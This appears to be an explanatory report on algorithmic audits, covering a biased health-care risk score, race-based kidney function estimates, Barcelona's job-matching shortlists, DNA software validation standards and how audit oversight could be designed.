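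Sicker people usually cost insurers more, but those costs reflect only the care that people receive. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every few months and costs her insurer $9,000 a year. The other cannot easily take time off work, sees a doctor twice a year and costs $5,000. Software that predicts cost correctly will give the second woman a lower score because she has received less care, and the lower score makes her less likely to be offered extra care.

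Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although everyone in the study had insurance. Black patients' costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The study did not establish why, but earlier research points to poverty, poor transport, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, and those with Black doctors accepted more of the preventive care they were offered.

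### Comparing patients with the same score

The auditors had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared Black and White patients who had the same score, first on what their care cost the next year and then on how ill they were.

Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs were nearly equal, averaging $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted cost equally well for both groups would have found almost nothing wrong.

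At the score that automatically qualified a patient, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension and kidney failure than White patients with the same scores. These measurements support the main result because a count of diagnoses can miss illnesses in people who seldom see a doctor.

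To estimate how many Black patients the programme was missing, the auditors simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase probably overstates what better software could achieve, because the auditors chose whom to swap using illnesses recorded during the year the score was supposed to predict.

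### What changed when the software predicted illness

The auditors then trained three new models on the same patients' records, each to predict a different outcome. The table gives percentages for the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all patients' active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
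| Total cost | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. In a programme with 1,000 places, about 126 would go to Black patients instead of other patients. The people selected would be sicker on average, so the change would not reduce inequality merely by making some patients worse off.

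The auditors contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The auditors and the manufacturer then tested replacing cost with an index that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, so it did not change anyone's care.

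New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but the regulators objected to using past spending to judge who needed care.

The company could have better defended itself by pointing out that these programmes are partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this made predicting cost reasonable. But the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so even a hospital that cared only about money might do better to predict avoidable costs.

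### Why this audit found the cause

Unlike the auditors of face-analysis software, Obermeyer and colleagues had more than black-box access. They had the software's inputs and scores, knew what it was trained to predict, and could see what happened to the patients afterwards. They also had a measure of need that did not depend on cost. Without that measure, they might have confirmed only that the software predicted cost well, even with full access to the code.

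The researchers obtained the records through a hospital that used the software, so the manufacturer could not block the audit or influence its findings. The manufacturer's cooperation became important later, when the company confirmed the result on national data and helped test a fix.

The hospital already had records of patients' race, so the auditors did not have to collect it. To protect patients' privacy, they published artificial data with similar statistical patterns instead of the real records. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the artificial data and found that when developers have no direct measure of illness, leaving some information out of a model trained on cost can make the model both fairer and better at identifying sick patients.

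The auditors also faced an easier ethical question than those who test software for detecting welfare fraud. Most people would agree that extra care is good for patients and should go to those who need it most, and correcting the score brought it closer to that purpose.

They still had to decide how to measure need. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), which reanalysed the artificial data, calls the number of chronic conditions an imperfect target too. A count treats mild and severe cases alike, and extra nursing would not necessarily help the sickest patients most. The audit also compared only Black and White patients and did not examine intersectional groups.

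### Whether patients' care improved

In 2019 the auditors and the manufacturer planned to include the improvements in a future version of the software. There seems to be no public evidence that this happened, or that patients received better care as a result. The company may have changed the product without announcing it.

Hospitals now report more testing. According to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 82% of those hospitals had evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias. A study of 2023 data, described by the University of Minnesota, found that only 44% tested for bias, although the two surveys may have counted differently. ASTP adds that fewer hospitals tested all or most of their models.

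These surveys do not show that hospitals are looking for the right flaw. A hospital that compared predicted and actual costs for each racial group could say it had tested for bias, but it would have missed the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

Evidence about patients is much scarcer. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a US government review, found 17 studies of how health-care algorithms affect racial differences in care or health. Twelve were modelling studies, which mostly estimated what would happen if doctors followed an algorithm. Only one of the 17, the 2019 audit, was about care-management scores.

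Nobody appears to have published a comparison of what happened to patients before and after a care-management score was corrected. The review describes such a comparison for a new score that American hospitals introduced for allocating lungs. Before the change, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of White patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%, though other changes in medicine may have contributed to the drop.

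Even a well-designed score only brings a patient to someone's attention. In the 2019 audit, 19.2% of the people who joined the programme were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, so doctors' judgement corrected very little of the bias.

Human decisions can also add inequalities. *Addressing racial, ethnic and language disparities in care management* (Quintanilla-Dieck, 2023) describes a study of 23,000 patients whom an algorithm had selected for a programme at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Doctors then decided which patients were suitable. After the researchers adjusted for medical and social risks, Asian patients had 26% lower odds of being chosen than White patients, and Spanish speakers had 21% lower odds than English speakers. Among patients who enrolled, Asian patients had 50% lower odds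 of getting a care plan. Correcting the score could not have fixed these differences, because they arose after the algorithm had selected the patients. The hospital group responded by translating programme materials into ten languages and starting to hire more diverse staff.

Correcting a score also does little about the unequal access to care that made cost a misleading measure of need. A patient admitted to the programme may get a nurse who arranges appointments and transport. But the programme has no more places than before, and most Black patients will not get one, so they will face the same obstacles to seeing a specialist.

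### Restoring waiting time to kidney patients

When the American transplant system corrected a formula for estimating kidney function, it went further by also compensating people the old formula had disadvantaged. The formula was public, and doctors and scholars had criticised it openly, so the correction did not depend on an algorithmic audit.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of race adjustments in estimates of kidney function. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. From 1999, the standard formula raised the estimate for every Black patient by 21%, on the grounds that Black people had more muscle on average. A later version raised it by 16%.

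Patients can generally be referred for a transplant when they start dialysis or when their estimated kidney function falls below about 20. Suppose a blood test gives an estimate of 18 without any adjustment for race. A White patient with that result would qualify, but the 16% increase for Black patients would raise a Black patient's estimate to 20.9, so that patient would have to become sicker before qualifying.

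In 2021 a task force of specialists and patients recommended removing race from the formula, and the national transplant network banned race-based estimates for its waiting list in July 2022. Some experts thought this put politics ahead of accuracy. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) argues more generally that leaving race out of risk assessments would harm patients of every race, because doctors would have less information. It quotes a guide by Obermeyer and others, which says race can improve a prediction if the algorithm is predicting the right thing.

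That argument is stronger for the kidney formula than for the care-management score, because the formula estimates kidney function itself. But a correction that is right for a group on average can be wrong for many of its members, and a wrong estimate of kidney function could delay a transplant. When doctors added a second blood marker, the adjustment for race fell to 8%, which suggests that better tests could replace at least part of it.

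The transplant network then adopted a rule for people already waiting. From January 2023, hospitals had to look for old test results that would have qualified Black candidates sooner and backdate their waiting time (UNOS, *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*). By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra time, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay. That is substantial, since the average wait for a kidney is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

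Researchers compared transplant rates before and after the rule. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the rule was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Other events may explain part of the increase, but it was measured in actual transplants, whereas the 84% reduction in bias was calculated from old records. Moving some people up a waiting list moves others down, but the study found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for other candidates (HCPLive, 2026).

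Many eligible people still received no adjustment. At a large transplant centre in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that only 109 of 274 Black candidates identified for possible adjustments had received one. Of the others, nine had died, 26 had left the list and 26 had already had a transplant. The hospital could not find a suitable test result for the remaining 104. Patients who had seen doctors least often were probably among the hardest to help, because they probably had fewer early blood tests. Some clinics had also reportedly erased old results that used the race-based formula.

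The remedy was possible because a hospital could recalculate the estimate from a single old blood test and a national body could order every transplant centre to do so. A hospital could also recalculate old care-management scores and offer places to patients it had overlooked. That would be a weaker remedy, because those patients would already have gone years without a nurse who might have kept them out of hospital.

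Hospitals must still check whether new kidney transplant candidates are owed waiting time. But ConsultantLive reports that the rise in transplant rates has stalled, and that Black patients still face obstacles to getting onto the waiting list.

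## How audits and their oversight can be designed to avoid these failures

Kidney patients recovered their waiting time because a national body could give orders to every transplant hospital. Few auditors have the backing of a body with that kind of power. Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits led to changes in products, policies or laws, and that journalists and campaign groups had more effect than academics. Investigations by the newsrooms ProPublica and The Markup, for instance, contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice made Facebook stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. The comparison is tilted towards journalists, since it sets two of the most prominent newsrooms against hundreds of ordinary academic papers. Still, academics may have had less effect because they mostly measured faults, and seldom made specific demands or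 organised people to press for them.

### Asking first whether the system should exist

Selbst and colleagues wanted designers to ask this question before writing any software, and Wang and colleagues wanted developers to be responsible for answering it. In practice, people tend to ask it late. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) traced 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems, usually after putting them into use.

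One of the 24 set the number of hours of home care that disabled people in Arkansas received. It cut many people's hours, and officials could not explain why to one recipient, who asked the state to turn the software off and go back to human assessments. The state resisted, and gave up the software only three years later, after a court had ruled against it. A review before launch could have checked, with little effort, whether officials would be able to explain a cut to the person affected.

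Johnson and colleagues needed cases with plenty of public documents, so the figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. They distinguish repairing a system from abandoning it, and point out that no repair will satisfy critics who object to the system's existence. A campaign's outcome depended partly on how visible the criticism was and on whether the public knew about the system.

The main objection to an early review is that the organisation that wants the system will usually conduct it. Refusing a system can also leave people with something worse. Amsterdam's welfare applicants went back to caseworkers who had their own biases, and research on how campaigns end does not show whether people were better off afterwards. A useful review would therefore have to examine the existing process as closely as the proposed one.

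### Giving affected people a share in the decisions

Vecchione and colleagues write that researchers in the early studies of housing and job discrimination considered partnership with community groups as important as the published report. They suggest reviving such partnerships through collective audits, in which volunteers share their own data with researchers.

There is good evidence that ordinary users notice things experts miss. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) cites several studies that found this and describes work with educators in Hawai'i to design auditing tools for their communities. It adds that much of the research on young people as auditors shows only that they can do the work and doesn't provide tools for it. There is much less evidence that participation changes what a company or government does.

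Taking part in an audit can also hurt people. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) points out that the people best able to recognise a demeaning result are often those it demeans, so a company that recruits them as testers exposes them to more such results. The company may then use their work for a purpose they would have opposed.

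Consent helps with the first problem but not much with the second. Neither the people pictured in Sony's FHIBE benchmark nor the benefit recipients whom Amsterdam consulted had the final say. To give participants a real share in the decisions, the organisation would have to agree in advance what they can decide, such as which harms to test for, who sees the results and what finding would end the project. Even then, a small panel cannot speak for everyone affected, and giving it a veto could deprive others of a system they want.

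### Examining the whole process

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. When an employer sends in a vacancy, an agency analyst chooses search terms and enters them into TalentClue, a commercial recruitment program. The analyst then shortlists candidates from the profiles it returns, and the employer decides whom to hire. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

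Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so an auditor who compared only registration and hiring would have found almost no gender disparity. The table shows a different pattern in the shortlists. It gives the percentage of women and men whom analysts shortlisted for each type of job.

| Type of job | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12 | 11.74 | 1.03 |
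| Full-time | 9.00 | 11.87 | 0.76 |
| Paying under €15,000 | 9.53 | 9.44 | 1.01 |
| Paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43 | 9.45 | 0.79 |
| Paying over €24,000 | 6.74 | 8.12 | 0.83 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly in full-time and better-paid jobs. The records also contained nobody over 55, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

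The audit could show where the disadvantage occurred but not what caused it. TalentClue's owner did not reveal how the program matches people to jobs, even to the agency that used it. The agency kept no record of analysts' search terms, and the data did not include candidates' qualifications. The same person can also appear in many pairings, which makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is.

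The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An audit in either year would have given a misleading picture of the other, so Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring. This is sensible, though it would also bring work to firms like Eticas.ai, where Galdón-Clavell is based.

Some faults arise only when one organisation relies on another's records. Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Data Patching*, interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had trouble using one institution's records at another. A certificate or medical report could be useless at the next office even though it was valid where it was issued and both offices had followed their own rules. Auditors who examined each office separately would have passed them both. Many of these cases involved ordinary documents, but the same problem could occur when one agency's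 software relies on another's data.

A broad audit can become vague. Birhane and colleagues found that audits had more effect when they named a target and made specific demands. Raji and colleagues recommend asking whether a company has broken a particular provision of housing law, instead of a question like "Is there bias?" The Barcelona audit suggests that an audit can be both broad and precise, since it followed one narrow question, who gets through, across several stages.

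### A standard that weak audits could meet

An audit that asks a precise question also needs a precise standard. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequences of lacking one in a field where mistakes can send people to prison.

American crime laboratories use software to interpret mixtures of DNA from several people, such as one swabbed from a shoe. An analyst enters the mixture, a suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed, divided by its probability if an unknown person did instead. A ratio of 10,000 means the evidence is 10,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed. The creators of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases.

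Before using such software, a laboratory must test it in a validation study. ASB 018, a national standard published in 2020, sets out what the study should include. Jin and colleagues read the five STRmix studies they could find in a public repository, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. They concluded that all five could count as meeting the standard even though they fell short of its aims.

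| Stage of the audit | Aim of the standard | What laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two gave the software the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate |
| Criteria | Decide beforehand what performance is acceptable | They used words such as "high" and "as expected", often without a figure |
| Testing | Cover the range of samples that the laboratory handles | All five tested accuracy only on DNA from one person, though they could have included simple two-person mixtures |
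| Judgement | Restrict the software's use where it fails | None ruled out any type of sample |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check the results | They often described the samples vaguely and left out data |

Giving the software the true number of contributors makes the test much too easy. In one of the New York studies, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then missed some of the contributors. Maryland's study reported false positive rates of up to 1.3% and concluded that the software had performed as expected. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons with people who had left no DNA would wrongly implicate about 13 of them.

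The standard allows all this because many of its requirements do not specify what a laboratory must do. Laboratories must "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate of the number of contributors, but they can comply by entering a few wrong numbers and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls, without measuring how often the software then implicates an innocent person. They must "address" accuracy, but need not say how much accuracy is enough. They must do "sufficient" testing, and Maryland tested the consistency of the software's results on a single four-person sample. Studies are meant to identify the software's limitations, but laboratories do not have to state any.

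It also does not specify who should do the work. According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, the software's developer supplied the summary and data. If the developer's staff also made the estimates, the study would be little evidence of how the laboratory's own analysts perform.

This vagueness can hurt defendants in two ways. Federal judges have excluded the software's results in at least two cases because the sample lay outside the range that the laboratory had validated, but a defendant cannot make that argument if the laboratory never stated a range. A weak study that complies with the standard can also help the prosecution. In another case, *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance as a reason to admit the evidence.

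Jin and colleagues do not show that anyone was wrongly convicted. Only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the five studies are older than the standard. The team deliberately read each requirement as leniently as possible, so a strict inspector might have failed some of the studies. Around 100 American laboratories have probably done such a study, but few have made it public. Two of the five authors regularly testify as experts in criminal cases, which gives them inside knowledge but may also bias them.

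Jin and colleagues recommend that standards name who must do each task, the minimum work required and which steps must come first. They also want defence lawyers to help write the standards, because laboratories naturally prefer rules that fit what they already do. A stricter rule might require a laboratory's own analysts to estimate the number of contributors in 50 mixtures of each type, and forbid casework on any type for which the error rate exceeded a limit the laboratory had announced before seeing the results. Each laboratory would still set its own limit, which addresses the possible objection that laboratories handle different samples and need flexibility.

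Even a clear standard can miss the harm it is meant to prevent. The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show children advertisements based on profiling, but it counts something as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of simulated TikTok accounts for ten days, each pairing a child with an adult who had the same interests. TikTok did not match formal advertisements to the children's interests, but it did match videos in which influencers or brands promoted products, five to eight times as strongly as it matched formal advertisements to the adults' interests. Three pairs is a small sample, and TikTok tailors all its videos to the viewer. Still, an auditor who tested only for compliance with this rule would have correctly reported that TikTok was obeying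 it.

### Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor can see

Paying auditors from an independent source is the proposal with the best evidence. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues therefore want a regulator or an accreditation body to select auditors, and an oversight board to discipline them, like the one that has supervised American financial auditors since the Enron scandal.

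Experience from factories and garages may not fully apply to algorithmic audits. An exhaust test has an agreed limit, while an auditor of hiring software has to decide what to measure, which takes knowledge of the product. The need for this knowledge also explains why the evidence on making firms change auditors regularly is mixed, since a new auditor is less attached to the client but knows less about it.

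*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) would let the audited company pay for the audit, as in financial auditing, if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. Trained auditors would check a system against public criteria, each clear enough for a definite yes or no, and publish at least part of the result. Its authors work for BABL AI, a firm that sells audits. They prefer that companies test their own systems and auditors then verify the evidence, because auditors who run the tests may be poor judges of their own work.

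The first audits under the Digital Services Act suggest how verification can go wrong. The largest platforms must be audited every year, by auditors they choose and pay. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the accounting firm EY's 2024 reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram with KPMG's report on TikTok. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's method of telling minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published no accuracy figure. For Facebook, it accepted the ages users gave. KPMG admitted that it could not get enough evidence to judge whether TikTok's recommendation settings had worked throughout the period.

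TikTok received a negative conclusion on that point, while the other platforms passed on equally weak evidence. If regulators reward confidence in this way, auditors will learn not to disclose what they could not check. The confidential versions of the reports may contain better evidence, and later audits may have improved. A regulator could correct the incentive by treating an admitted gap as a reason for more testing and by rejecting any favourable conclusion that comes without figures.

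Outsiders can do some of that testing without a company's permission, as the TikTok study did, and better methods are reducing the number of queries they need. In a test on software for detecting hate speech that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method in *Audit Me If You Can* measured the gap between groups with 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for a standard method. Legal risk is often a bigger obstacle than the amount of testing required. Raji and colleagues recount that researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that Europe's system of AI audits needs researchers and civil society groups as well as official assessors.

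Even when a company lets auditors in, it may show them only what it chooses. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, whose audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. Software auditors could guard against such preparation by choosing the test cases themselves and running them unannounced.

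### Duties to publish and to act

An audit report is of little use if nobody can read it. HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see an audit it had commissioned, according to Raji and colleagues. The company stopped analysing applicants' faces only after EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

Publication alone is often not enough. New York's Local Law 144 lets an employer publish a bad result and keep using the tool, and British police chiefs dropped their higher threshold for face searches without telling the public. A duty to act might require an organisation to state, by a fixed date, what it will change, and to tell the regulator if it later reverses the change. If testing is voluntary, organisations can fairly object that this duty punishes those that look for faults. The objection is much weaker if every organisation has to test and the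 regulator can check which ones have.

Regulators also need to hear about harm that no audit was designed to detect. Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting incidents, like those for medicines and aviation. Complaints about American nursing homes predict their performance at later inspections. However, residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to city hotlines, so a regulator that relied only on complaints would overlook some of the people at greatest risk. It would also need to conduct random inspections.

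### Power to stop a system and compensate people

Courts have so far provided much of this power. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an order that stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities. But litigation is slow, and it helps only people who know an algorithm affected them and can find a lawyer.

A regulator could act sooner if the law let it suspend a system that exceeded an agreed error rate. Suspension also harms people who depend on the service, so the organisation would need a fallback ready, such as enough caseworkers to take over.

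Compensation depends on records. Hospitals used old blood tests to restore kidney patients' waiting time, but Barcelona Activa could not do anything similar for its candidates because it did not record which profiles TalentClue had left out. Requiring such records would make compensation possible, but it would also mean storing more personal information about people who may already distrust the system.

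### Banning some uses instead of auditing them

From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Staff followed, confronted or expelled customers because of false matches, and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the company used the system mainly in neighbourhoods with disproportionately few White residents, with poor photographs and badly trained staff. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting that false matches were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities and that the company had not taken proper precautions.

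People who favour bans can point out that the harm lasted eight years. An audit of the software alone could have missed much of that harm, because it came partly from where and how Rite Aid used the system. A ban means the people affected don't have to prove each new fault, and it can cover uses that would be wrong even if the software made no mistakes.

The federation prefers to regulate how people use the technology. Police in New Delhi have used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and an estimated 131 million Americans use it every day, mostly for tasks such as unlocking a phone. A complete ban would end those uses too. The federation accepts that a human check is not enough, and wants strict rules on picture quality and on how staff interpret a match, with restrictions where the likely harm outweighs the benefit. But its report explicitly excludes mass surveillance, so its argument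 does not answer critics such as Hassein, who fear accurate recognition more than mistaken identification.

Much of this disagreement disappears when a ban covers a particular use rather than a whole technology. Using face recognition to unlock one's own phone is very different from a shop using it to search for someone. A ban makes most sense where people cannot refuse, where a mistake does irreversible harm, or where the purpose is unacceptable. Where most people accept the purpose, as with giving extra care to the sick, a ban would remove a benefit that a good audit can improve.

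The Rite Aid order falls between the two approaches. It temporarily bans one company from using facial recognition because of how that company behaved, and leaves other shops free to use it. The regulator also needed evidence about false matches to justify the order, and somebody has to inspect the stores to make sure the cameras are no longer matching faces.
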